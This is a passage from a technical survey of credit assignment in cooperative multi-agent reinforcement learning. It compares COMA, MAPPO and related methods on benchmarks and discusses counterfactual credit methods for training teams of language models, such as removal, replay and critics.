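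In 2021, Lyu and colleagues compared joint and local critics more directly. Both kinds received histories instead of the true state, and neither had a baseline. The researchers chose settings by grid search, which tries every combination from a list, and usually ran each method 20 times. On most tasks, including StarCraft II battles and a pursuit game, the two performed about equally well, as their equal expected gradients would suggest. Where the results differed, local critics were usually steadier.

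In Cleaner, two agents earn rewards for each new cell they visit in a maze with two routes. They do best by splitting up, but agents trained with a joint critic both took the longer route. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to the joint critic's noisier updates. They argue that an agent whose policy keeps shifting does not cover its route properly, which makes sending both agents down the longer route look better. They give the same explanation for the joint critic's poor result in Dec-Tiger.

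In three navigation tasks (Find Treasure, Cross and Antipodal), agents need to coordinate only during the few steps when they might collide. Agents with local critics learned these tasks reliably, while agents with a joint critic struggled in some runs to find the best solution.

In Capture Target, agents must reach a moving target at the same moment. As the grid grew from 4 by 4 to 12 by 12, the joint critic fell further behind the local critics. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to multi-observation variance, the noise that comes from what teammates have seen, and write that a larger grid increases this variance "and nothing else". That claim is too strong, because a larger grid also makes success rarer and gives the joint critic many more situations to learn. The trend is consistent with their theory but doesn't show that the variance caused it.

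### Two methods built on PPO

Most comparisons now include two methods based on PPO, which reuses a batch of data for several updates. For each recorded action it computes the importance ratio $\rho$ and then maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A\big),$$

where $A$ is the advantage and "clip" keeps the ratio within the stated limits. If agent 1 chose cereal half the time when it collected the data, and $\epsilon$ is 0.1, a positive advantage stops raising the probability of cereal once it reaches 0.55.

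Independent PPO (IPPO) runs this for each agent with a critic that sees only that agent's observations. Multi-agent PPO (MAPPO) gives the critic the global state. Both usually compute the advantage by generalised advantage estimation, which adds up the temporal-difference errors $\delta$:

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}.$$

With $\lambda = 0$ this is the ordinary one-step error. With $\lambda = 1$ the later values cancel, leaving the actual return minus the current value.

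MAPPO gives all agents the same advantage, so it does not separate their contributions. Even so, *Self-Supervised On-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Proximal Policy Optimisation* (2026) counts MAPPO and IPPO among the dominant on-policy methods for cooperative teams.

### Where COMA stands in later benchmarks

Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, compared nine methods on 25 tasks. In each of the four main environments they picked one task, tuned every method on it by grid search with three runs per setting, and used the best settings for all the environment's tasks. The final results come from five runs. Besides IPPO and MAPPO, the study includes two simpler methods, IA2C and MAA2C, which have the same kinds of critic but make only one update per batch and do not clip. These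 are the highest average returns on the four tasks used for tuning:

| Task | IA2C | IPPO | MAA2C | MAPPO | COMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker-Listener, a navigation task | −12.6 | −13.1 | −10.7 | −10.7 | −30.4 |
| StarCraft II, 3 stalkers and 5 zealots | 18.6 | 13.4 | 20.0 | 20.4 | 18.9 |
| Foraging, 3 agents | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| Warehouse, 4 robots | 26.3 | 31.8 | 32.5 | 49.4 | 1.2 |

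Outside the simple matrix games, COMA was competitive only on the StarCraft map in this table. On a harder StarCraft map with a mixed army, it scored 7.0 to MAPPO's 17.8. Part of that gap could be because COMA's settings suited only the map it was tuned on. This cannot explain its weak results in the table's other three rows, because Papoudakis and colleagues tuned COMA on those tasks.

MAA2C, which is essentially the central state-value method that COMA beat in 2017, outperformed COMA here. Su and colleagues ran a similar comparison on six StarCraft II maps, with five runs per method, and a central state-value critic with an ordinary temporal-difference error beat COMA on all six.

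Papoudakis and colleagues also tested the Climb Game, repeated for 25 rounds. IA2C, IPPO, MAA2C and MAPPO all earned exactly 175, or 7 per round. Their agents had therefore stopped choosing the safe third action but had not found the best pair of actions, worth 11 per round. COMA averaged 185, with a confidence interval of ±49, so its baseline did not reliably solve the coordination problem either.

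COMA scored even lower on the harder tasks in *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Complex Fully Cooperative Tasks* (Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2025). The study ran eleven methods five times each, with default settings for COMA, MAPPO and MAA2C. On seven foraging tasks, COMA never scored above 0.03, while MAA2C scored between 0.52 and 0.98 on six of them. In a cramped kitchen from the cooking game Overcooked, COMA scored 0.2, MAPPO 280 and MAA2C 287.

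COMA did better in Spread, where agents must cover landmarks without colliding. With four agents, it scored −1,177, close to MAA2C's −1,190, though MAPPO did better, at −971. MAPPO also failed on some tasks, earning 0.3 in another Overcooked kitchen where MAA2C earned 488.

Zhao and Xie used COMA's advantage in the MAPPO framework and trained this version five times on each of eleven StarCraft II maps. It won between 0% and 7% of battles, depending on the map, while MAPPO won between 40% and 99.5%. It won 0.5% on the map with three stalkers and five zealots, where Papoudakis and colleagues had found COMA competitive. The two results are not directly comparable, because Zhao and Xie reported win rates after 8 million steps, while Papoudakis and colleagues reported returns after up to 40 million.

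These benchmarks also provide some evidence about what information a critic should receive. On the newer StarCraft maps that Zhao and Xie used, IPPO and MAPPO were within about 7 percentage points of each other with five units per side, and each led at least once. With ten units, MAPPO led on all three maps, by 5 to 18 points. This does not contradict the advantage that Lyu and colleagues found for local critics, because neither PPO method's critic distinguishes between teammates' actions. The comparison only tests how much of the situation the critic can observe.

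The later results are not fully independent of one another, because Papadopoulos and colleagues built on the code library that Papoudakis and colleagues had released, and Zhao and Xie took their version of COMA from it. A flaw in that library could have affected all three studies. None of them repeated the experiments on the original four maps.

### Possible reasons for the gap

With exact critics, COMA and MAPPO have the same expected gradient at a given policy before any clipping. The large differences in their performance must therefore come from errors in the critics, noise in the gradient estimates or the way the methods use data.

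#### PPO-style updates

MAPPO's clipped, repeated updates are not the main reason it outperforms COMA. MAA2C lacks them and still beats COMA by a wide margin, and COMA did no better when Zhao and Xie gave it the same kind of update. They gave COMA a tighter clipping limit than MAPPO (0.05 instead of 0.1) and half as many passes over each batch. But their own method, MACA, won 83% of battles on one map and 68% on another with the same settings, so the settings alone are unlikely to explain COMA's near-zero scores.

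PPO-style updates help other methods on some tasks. MAPPO and MAA2C both use a central state-value critic, but MAPPO scored 49.4 on the warehouse task and MAA2C scored 32.5. Papoudakis and colleagues attribute the difference to MAPPO's repeated use of each batch.

#### Reliance on the critic's value for the chosen action

Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Per-Agent Advantage Estimation for Multi-Agent Policy Optimization*, attribute COMA's poor performance to its use of one-step estimates. They trained teams of three in a simulated battle where one agent stopped for no reason with a probability of 5%. All methods used the same PPO-style update and differed only in how they estimated the advantage. COMA's advantage distinguished the misbehaving agent better than two of the alternatives did, but COMA won clearly fewer battles than any other method.

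Their own estimator, GPAE, keeps the counterfactual baseline $b_i$ but combines it with rewards from several steps:

$$\hat A_{i,t} = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l \big( r_{t+l} + \gamma\, b_{i,t+l+1} - b_{i,t+l} \big).$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the later baselines cancel, leaving the actual return minus the current baseline. Among the methods that used several steps, those that identified the misbehaving agent more clearly also tended to win more, up to a point. A counterfactual baseline can therefore work well when the rest of the estimate is sound. But the test does not fully isolate the effect of the number of steps, because GPAE also learns its baseline directly, without needing a separate value for each action.

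#### Errors for rarely tried actions

That second difference matters because the critic has little data on actions the agent seldom takes. Suppose agent 2 pours milk, agent 1 picks cereal 90% of the time, and the critic estimates the payoff of pickles with milk as 4 when it is actually 0. COMA's baseline becomes 3.1. Cereal gets an advantage of −0.1 and pickles get +0.9, so the average update is −0.09, although the true gradient with milk is +0.27. Agent 1 moves towards the worse food until the critic corrects its error. If the program multiplied the score by the actual payoff minus the same baseline, the average update would equal the true gradient of +0.27.

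Su and colleagues suggest that such errors made COMA's training unstable, but they did not test this. *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026) likewise argues that the baseline is accurate only if the agent has tried each action often enough in each state. The best evidence that the critic matters is the earlier experiment by Wang, Han and colleagues, in which a version of COMA with an additive critic kept learning on a map where ordinary COMA got worse. But an additive critic also makes the gradient less noisy, so the experiment does not establish that the critic's errors on rarely tried actions made ordinary COMA worse.

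Critic errors may do the most harm when rewards are rare. Before a team has received any reward, an untrained critic still gives slightly different values to different actions, and COMA updates its policies based on those differences. This would fit COMA's very low scores in the foraging and warehouse tasks, but none of these studies measured it. Papoudakis and colleagues make a related guess that critics that take all agents' observations and actions as input need more frequent rewards to learn.

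*Transformer-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Long-Range Interactions* (2025) computes counterfactual advantages from MAPPO's state-value critic rather than from joint action values, on the grounds that such a critic is more stable.

#### Noise in the gradient

Papoudakis and colleagues write that COMA's advantage had very high variance, but none of their nine methods differs from COMA only in its baseline. Kuba and colleagues replaced only COMA's counterfactual baseline, using the minimum-variance one instead, and results improved. High variance therefore accounts for some of COMA's weakness. But they ran this comparison on three easy maps, so it does not show how much of the gap on hard maps a better baseline would close.

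Zhao and Xie also varied the baseline within MACA, which normally mixes three of them. The win rates on two maps were:

| Baselines used in MACA | 5 marines vs 6 | 10 units per side |
|---|---|---|
| all three | 87.0% | 75.8% |
| all except the counterfactual baseline | 78.1% | 61.9% |
| state value only | 79.2% | 55.8% |
| counterfactual baseline only | 0.9% | 0.3% |

The counterfactual baseline helped as part of the mixture but not on its own. A fall from 79% to 1% is surprisingly large for a change that leaves the expected gradient the same. This may be because the two versions differed in more than the baseline. Zhao and Xie describe the state-value version as equivalent to MAPPO, which uses actual rewards from several steps, and the counterfactual version as essentially COMA, which relies on the critic's estimate of the chosen action's value.

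#### Exploration and coordination

Foerster and colleagues tried critics that split the value between agents, then attributed the limit on team size to exploration rather than to the central critic. Exploration is hard when rewards are rare, but IA2C and MAA2C learned the warehouse task that COMA failed to learn, so the task's difficulty alone cannot explain the difference. COMA may explore less effectively, perhaps because its noisy early updates commit agents to poor actions, but this is a conjecture.

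Zhao and Xie also relay the suggestion that COMA's agents prefer safe but mediocre actions because the better ones depend on teammates whose policies are still poor. The Climb Game shows that this problem is real. But it comes from the expected gradient, which MAPPO shares, so it doesn't explain well why COMA does so much worse than MAPPO.

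## Counterfactual credit for teams of language models

COMA computes its baseline by summing over every action an agent could have taken. A StarCraft unit has perhaps ten actions, but a language model acts by writing a whole text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are $10^{2560}$ possible texts of 512 tokens, so no network can have an output for each.

The score is still easy to compute. A language model writes one token at a time, so the log-probability of a text is a sum over its tokens,

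$$\log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i) = \sum_m \log \pi_i\big(a_i^m \mid h_i, a_i^{<m}\big),$$

and one pass of the network over the finished text gives every term. Treating each token as a separate action would make COMA's sum possible again. But rewards usually depend on the complete answer, and Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Decentralized LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Actor Critic*, argue that credit for single tokens would be too sparse to be informative. They treat the whole response as one action.

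In many teams, later agents also read what earlier ones wrote, as when one model drafts a plan and another follows it. A baseline that holds the second model's text fixed can then bias the first model's gradient, as it did in the example where agent 2 saw the food before pouring the drink.

Language models have an advantage over StarCraft units because a program can often run the team again with one text changed. The program can draw another text from the same agent, delete the agent, or restart a recorded run from the point where the agent wrote, so it doesn't have to average over all possible texts.

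### Retention and removal

Ben-Gal and Tong study teams in which several agents write texts and a mechanism turns them into one output, which alone earns a reward. In a routed team, $K$ agents answer the same question without seeing each other's answers, and a router deploys one of them. The router gives each answer a score $s_j$ and picks answer $j$ with probability

$$p_j = (1-\epsilon)\,\frac{e^{s_j/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{s_k/\tau}} + \frac{\epsilon}{K},$$

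where a low temperature $\tau$ favours the top score and $\epsilon$ is the share of picks made at random.

Measuring an agent's contribution requires defining the team without that contribution. Retention keeps the agent in the team and averages over what it might have written, while removal deletes the agent and runs the smaller team. Let $q(S)$ be the expected reward when the texts of the agents in group $S$ are fixed and the other agents are handled by either retention or removal. Agent $i$'s contribution to the group is then $q(S \cup \{i\}) - q(S)$.

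Retention includes both advantages from the earlier sections as special cases. If $S$ contains all the other agents, the contribution is the counterfactual advantage, and if $S$ is empty, it is the local advantage. For cereal with milk under uniform policies, agent 1 contributes 1.5 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. Adding one agent and then the other gives $0.5 + 1.5 = 2$, which is the payoff of 3 minus the mean payoff of 1. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that when agents interact, no assignment of one number to each agent can sum to the correct total for every group. The Shapley value, a standard measure from game theory, averages each agent's contribution over all orders of joining and would give each agent 1 here.

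Every retention contribution keeps an agent's expected gradient correct. Removal is guaranteed to do so only when all the other agents stay, because the first term is then the actual team's reward. Removal also requires that the team still work without the agent, and a team made up of a planner followed by a solver may not.

Ben-Gal and Tong illustrate removal with two agents whose answers are either right, with a reward of 1, or wrong, with a reward of 0. The router deploys agent 1's answer with probability 0.8 and agent 2's with probability 0.2. The retention column below assumes that agent 1 is right 60% of the time:

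| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Team's expected reward | Agent 1's removal contribution | Agent 1's retention contribution | Paid to agent 1 if only the selected agent is rewarded | Reward displaced from agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 1.0 | 0 | +0.32 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| right | wrong | 0.8 | +0.8 | +0.32 | 0.8 | 0 |
| wrong | right | 0.2 | −0.8 | −0.48 | 0 | 0.8 |
| wrong | wrong | 0 | 0 | −0.48 | 0 | 0 |

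When both answers are right, the team would do just as well without agent 1, so its removal contribution is 0. Its retention contribution is +0.32 because a right answer is better than its average answer. Under either measure, a right answer from agent 1 scores 0.8 higher than a wrong one, whatever agent 2 wrote, so the two measures give the same expected update.

### Why rewarding only the selected agent is biased

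Winner-take-all, a simple training rule, gives the reward only to the agent whose answer the router deploys. In every row of the table, agent 1's average reward under this rule equals its removal contribution plus the reward displaced from agent 2, which is what agent 2 would have earned on the 80% of picks that went to agent 1. When both answers are right, agent 1 receives 0.8 on average, even though removing it would not change the team's reward.

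With fixed routing probabilities, this excess credit introduces no bias, because it depends only on agent 2's answer and so works as a baseline. Bias appears when an agent's text influences the router. Suppose agent 2 is always right and agent 1 uses two styles equally often. Its plain answers are always right, and the router deploys them half the time. Its confident answers are right only 70% of the time, but the router deploys them 80% of the time.

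The team's average reward is 1 when agent 1 is plain and $0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 1 = 0.76$ when it is confident. The true gradient for the logit of the confident style is therefore $0.25 \times (0.76 - 1) = -0.06$. Winner-take-all gives agent 1 an average reward of 0.5 for plain answers and 0.56 for confident ones, so its gradient is +0.015. Agent 1 therefore learns to sound confident, which lowers the team's average reward.

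Ben-Gal and Tong prove that each agent follows the exact gradient of its own expected reward under this rule, and that the bias comes from the reward the agent takes from its competitors. In the example, agent 2's expected reward falls from 0.5 to 0.2 when agent 1 is confident. This drop adds $0.25 \times 0.3 = 0.075$ to agent 1's gradient, raising it from −0.06 to +0.015.

### Routed teams on arithmetic problems

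Ben-Gal and Tong tested these signals on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems. Each agent was a Llama model with three billion parameters and its own small set of trainable weights. An agent wrote four answers to each problem, and the program graded only the answers that the router deployed.

To compute a removal contribution, the program needs the rewards of answers that nobody graded. It therefore predicts each answer's reward, and if the router deploys that answer, it corrects the prediction and divides the correction by the probability of deployment. This keeps the estimate unbiased, but when the router puts most of its probability on a few answers, the probabilities of the others can be tiny, and dividing by them causes the 15-fold noise mentioned earlier.

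A variant without the division in its baseline gave less noisy updates, with a mean square 0.73 times that of the shared reward. This variant predicts an answer's reward from the share of other answers to the same problem that reach the same number. The reduction in noise disappeared when the prediction came from the router's own learned model. The updates were noisier than with the shared reward when the program also divided each group's signals by their standard deviation, as many training methods for language models do.

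With three agents, the less noisy signal did not improve training. Over seven runs of 500 updates, accuracy on the test problems rose by 3.3 percentage points with the variant, 3.4 with the original removal estimate and 4.6 with the shared reward. All four of Ben-Gal and Tong's preregistered predictions about training failed.

They then built teams of nine. Three agents stayed untrained, and the other six were three identical copies of each of two agents. Within each set of copies, one learned from the shared reward, one from winner-take-all and one from the removal estimate. The router picked uniformly at random, which kept the division mild and made winner-take-all unbiased. These are the average changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

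| Learning rate | Shared reward | Winner-take-all | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000005 | +0.3 | +2.1 | +4.6 |
| 0.00001 | +2.8 | +6.5 | +4.9 |
| 0.00002 | −11.7 | +2.4 | +8.3 |
| 0.00004 | −45.2 | −10.9 | −7.5 |
| 0.00008 | −58.4 | −56.0 | −49.7 |

At the three lowest rates, the removal copy beat the shared-reward copy in 24 of 30 comparisons. At a rate of 0.00002, four of the ten shared-reward copies ended more than five points below the untrained agent, but none of the removal copies did. The removal copy also beat the winner-take-all copy in 21 of 30 comparisons, which is too few to rule out chance.

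This is good evidence that less noise allows faster learning, but the design is close to a best case for removing noise. The router deploys another agent's answer eight times out of nine, so the shared reward usually doesn't depend on what a given agent wrote. The nine agents also never read each other's answers.

### Removing one agent from a chain

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, apply removal to a team whose members do read each other. A Thinker writes out some reasoning, and a Solver reads it and gives the final answer. Their method, CCPO, also has the Solver answer from the question alone, and credits the Thinker with the difference:

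$$\Delta_{\text{Thinker}} = R_{\text{team}} - R_{\text{Solver alone}}.$$

The Thinker gets no credit for the team's success if the Solver would have been right alone, and it gets a negative signal if its help turns the Solver's right answer into a wrong one.

They prove that the subtraction leaves the Thinker's expected gradient unchanged, as long as the reward in the run without an agent does not depend on what that agent wrote. CCPO satisfies this condition because the Solver's solo run never includes the Thinker's text. A longer chain could violate it, for example if the program deleted the Thinker's text but kept a third agent's comments on it.

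The proof doesn't cover all of CCPO. Removing the Solver would leave no answer to grade, so the Solver learns from a mixture of the team's reward and its own solo reward. CCPO also reshapes and normalises the credit before using it.

Subtracting the solo reward also doesn't necessarily reduce noise much. Suppose the team solves a problem 70% of the time and the Solver alone solves it 60% of the time. The mean square of the signal is 0.70 for the team's reward, 0.46 for CCPO's difference, and 0.21 for the team's reward minus its average of 0.7. For a given problem, the solo run is independent of the team's run, so subtracting its reward adds random variation without cancelling any of the variation in the team's reward.

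The main experiments used GRPO, which samples several answers to each problem and already subtracts the group's average. The zero-bias result therefore does not explain why CCPO should beat a shared reward in these experiments. Any real gain would have to come from the reshaping or normalisation of the credit, or from the Solver's mixed reward.

The measured gains were mostly small. With four base models, CCPO scored 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points higher than the shared reward on MATH500, or 5 to 11 of its 500 problems. Across the mathematics benchmarks reported for GRPO, CCPO was ahead in 13 of 18 comparisons. On AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, it scored 35% against the shared reward's 20% with one model, but 45% against 57.5% with another. With a different optimiser and an OLMo model, CCPO was behind on MATH500, at 84.4% against 87.0%.

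Li and colleagues acknowledge that the gains vary. They found the shared reward competitive, especially where the Solver can already solve many problems alone. CCPO needs extra runs, but they did not give the methods equal computation.

### Replaying a recorded run

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, keep the agent and change only its message. Their method, C3, records everything the agents read and write. To evaluate a message, it returns to the point where the agent was about to write, draws several alternatives from the agent's policy, and lets the rest of the team finish the task after each one. Each alternative's value is the average reward of the runs that follow it, and its baseline is the average value of the other alternatives.

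In C3's two-agent team, a Reasoner writes a plan and an Actor solves the problem. For each problem, C3 draws two plans and four solutions per plan. If three solutions are correct under the first plan and one under the second, the plans have values of 0.75 and 0.25, so their advantages over each other are +0.5 and −0.5. C3 compares each solution only with the other three that follow the same plan. A correct solution under the first plan therefore gets $1 - \tfrac{2}{3} = +\tfrac{1}{3}$, while the only correct solution under the second gets +1.

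The later agents respond again to each alternative, which avoids the bias from holding their replies fixed. In the version of the Morning Game where agent 2 always matches its drink to the food, replaying the game with agent 1 choosing pickles leads agent 2 to choose vodka instead of repeating its earlier choice of milk.

#### When a replay is exact

The replay has the correct distribution only if the record contains everything that affects what happens next. Chen, Sun and colleagues call this condition "the trace is the state". It holds in their mathematics teams because each agent's input consists of the question, earlier messages and fixed instructions. Teams that use tools must also record tool results, memory contents and decisions about who acts next. The replay may redraw random components, but this adds noise.

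*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) shows with a small example how much a hidden variable can matter. Suppose an agent chooses between two tools, its choice always matches a hidden setting, and it always succeeds. If the first tool works under either setting and the second only under its own, the first is better by ½. If the roles are reversed, the first is worse by ½. The recorded text, choices and rewards are identical in both cases. Feeding the text back into the model restores neither the hidden setting nor the exact internal state of the running model.

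#### The objection to removal

Chen, Sun and colleagues argue that deleting an agent's message estimates the wrong quantity. The later agents receive an input they would not normally see, so the result measures the value of the agent's presence instead of the value of what it wrote, however many runs are used.

The objection correctly identifies an error in measuring credit, but the error matters less for training. It is the same for every message the agent could have written at that point, as the objection's proponents point out, so it doesn't change the order of the alternatives. For the policy gradient, such an offset is part of the baseline, so CCPO's zero-bias result is compatible with the objection. Removal can still mislead anyone who uses it to compare agents, and a large offset makes the gradient noisier.

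They measured the offset at 150 decision points in a three-agent team. At the 52 points where the later answers depended most on the message and the alternatives seemed to differ in value, the offset averaged +0.02, but its absolute size averaged 0.20. Part of that size is sampling error, because each estimate of the team's normal reward came from 16 runs.

#### Noise in longer teams

If a program spreads $B$ runs evenly over $n$ alternatives, the noise in each advantage has variance

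$$\frac{\sigma^2 n^2}{B(n-1)},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the reward after a given message. The measured noise was between 0.90 and 1.07 times this value in teams with two to ten decision points. Chen, Sun and colleagues emphasise that the formula has no term for the number of agents. But $\sigma^2$ includes the luck of every later agent, and it was about twice as large in their ten-agent chain as in their two-agent chain.

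The differences between alternatives also shrank. The table gives results for the first message in each team, with four alternatives and four runs for each. Reliability is the rank correlation between the advantages from one half of the runs and those from the other half:

| Team | Variance of the alternatives' true values | Noise variance of a four-run average | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-agent chain | 0.077 | 0.023 | 0.64 |
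| 2 agents, two turns each | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.46 |
| planner, two parallel solvers, integrator | 0.025 | 0.033 | 0.28 |
| 3-agent chain | 0.014 | 0.038 | 0.16 |
| 5-agent chain | 0.011 | 0.041 | 0.15 |
| 10-agent chain | 0.003 | 0.049 | 0.01 |

In the ten-agent chain, each alternative would need about 65 runs before the noise variance fell to the level of the true differences, compared with one or two runs in the two-agent chain. The first agent in the long chain only restates the question, so there may be little to credit. Even so, an unbiased estimate with a reliability of 0.01 is of no practical use for ranking messages.

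#### Reusing the same luck

*Same Luck, Different Choice* (Surio, Engel and colleagues, 2026) introduces TWICE, a method that reduces the variance of replay for a single agent that answers questions with a search tool. A language model can choose each token by adding random noise to every token's logit and taking the highest sum. TWICE draws an alternative decision with fresh noise, then reuses the original run's noise for the later turns. If the decision makes little difference, both runs tend to end the same way, and their rewards cancel when subtracted.

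Unlike the random numbers that two agents shared in the earlier example, this shared noise adds no bias, because it is independent of the decision being evaluated and each run on its own is an ordinary sample from the policy. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two outcomes, the variance of their difference is $1-\rho$ times what it would be with independent noise. The share of decisions whose credit had the wrong sign fell from 21.7% to 6.9%.

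A model with three billion parameters averaged 42.7% on seven question-answering benchmarks with TWICE and 40.3% with a replay method that draws new noise. Both methods generated the same number of tokens. GRPO reached 37.4% with about 40% fewer tokens. The same idea should work for a team whose tools are deterministic, though Surio and colleagues tested only one agent.

### Critics for language-model teams

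Replay requires extra text for every decision it evaluates. Liu, Chen and colleagues calculate the cost for teams that draw $K$ joint responses at every turn and continue each of them separately. With $n$ agents and $H$ turns, one task takes

$$nK\,\frac{K^H - 1}{K - 1}$$

calls to a language model. Two agents with four turns and four responses per turn need 680 calls, compared with eight for a single run. The authors propose critics instead, which learn from single runs.

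They compare a joint critic, which estimates the value of all agents' histories together, with local critics, which each estimate the value of one agent's history. In both cases, the actor multiplies its score by the temporal-difference error. Neither kind of critic takes the current responses as input, so the agents get no counterfactual advantage, and with the joint critic they all get the same signal.

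On short writing tasks with frequent rewards, the joint and local critics did about as well as MAGRPO, a critic-free method that Liu, Liang and colleagues introduced in *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026). MAGRPO compares a team's reward with the average reward over a group of runs and gives all agents the same advantage. On coding tasks with rare rewards and on longer Minecraft tasks, the joint critic did better, while MAGRPO needed many more samples and the local critics failed to converge.

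By contrast, local critics were usually steadier in the small tasks of Lyu and colleagues. Liu, Chen and colleagues expect local critics to struggle because teammates keep learning. The theorem that joint critics give noisier gradients also assumes that the critics have converged and that they estimate the values of actions, so it does not apply directly to these experiments.

Even a joint critic has to work out the state of the task from long conversations. Chen, Liu and Amato (2026), in *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration*, add a small recurrent network that summarises what each agent knows. After each training episode, the program labels the facts that the agent could not see and the action that its partner took, and the network learns to predict both. The summaries are the joint critic's input, and each actor also receives its own. The table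 shows success rates, or answer-matching scores for the two search tasks, in percent:

| Task for two agents | One trained model | Team with joint critic | Team with joint critic and summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering resources in Minecraft | 70.1 | 78.4 | 92.8 |
| Building a bridge in Minecraft | 30.1 | 80.6 | 94.4 |
| Searching in several languages | 51.9 | 45.1 | 53.2 |
| Combining several sources | 19.7 | 47.6 | 58.5 |
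| Operating a simulated phone | 55.8 | 59.2 | 77.5 |
| Editing files | 66.9 | 58.9 | 73.0 |

The summaries helped on every task, although each evaluation set contained only 3 to 30 tasks. They also changed what the actors could see, so the gains do not measure how much the critic improved. On two tasks, the team with the plain joint critic did worse than a single model.

### Replay compared with critics

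Chen, Sun and colleagues compared how well the two approaches ranked four alternative plans from the Reasoner. They used the average reward over 16 new runs per plan as the reference. C3's rankings, based on four runs per plan, had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the reference, close to the 0.73 between two such references. The correlation was 0.29 for a critic that estimated each plan's value.

That critic was a small pretrained network with training data from only 400 decision points. More data did not close the gap, but a larger critic might do better. The critic also ranked plans without any new runs, while C3 used 16 runs for each set of four plans. At least on these problems, the critic's predictions were a poor substitute for running the team.

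They also trained the two-agent team with C3, MAGRPO and MAPPO, whose critic values only the situation before each message. With a limit of 512 tokens per message, the team solved 82.8% of MATH500 when trained with C3, 74.5% with MAGRPO and 69.3% with MAPPO, averaged over five training runs. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, C3 reached 89.5% and MAPPO 88.9%, while the untrained model already solved 88.5%. The large gap under the short limit may therefore partly reflect how well each method taught the model to finish within the limit. The methods also scaled their updates differently, since MAPPO divided each message's advantage by the message's length and C3 did not.

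In the two-agent team, replay even saved computation. Generating two plans and four solutions for each plan takes ten messages, while eight separate runs take 16. With the longer limit, C3 generated 120 million tokens during training, while MAPPO generated 192 million. The saving depends on short chains and few alternatives. In a ten-agent chain, generating four alternatives for every message and four runs from each alternative would take about 760 messages per problem, compared with ten for a single run.

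*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) covers 84 works up to May 2026 and identifies only one, C3, that explicitly estimates the counterfactual value of single messages. C3 was tested only on mathematics problems with checkable answers. The studies of joint critics used longer tasks, where a critic should save the most computation, but compared the critics with methods that give the whole team one signal, not with replay.
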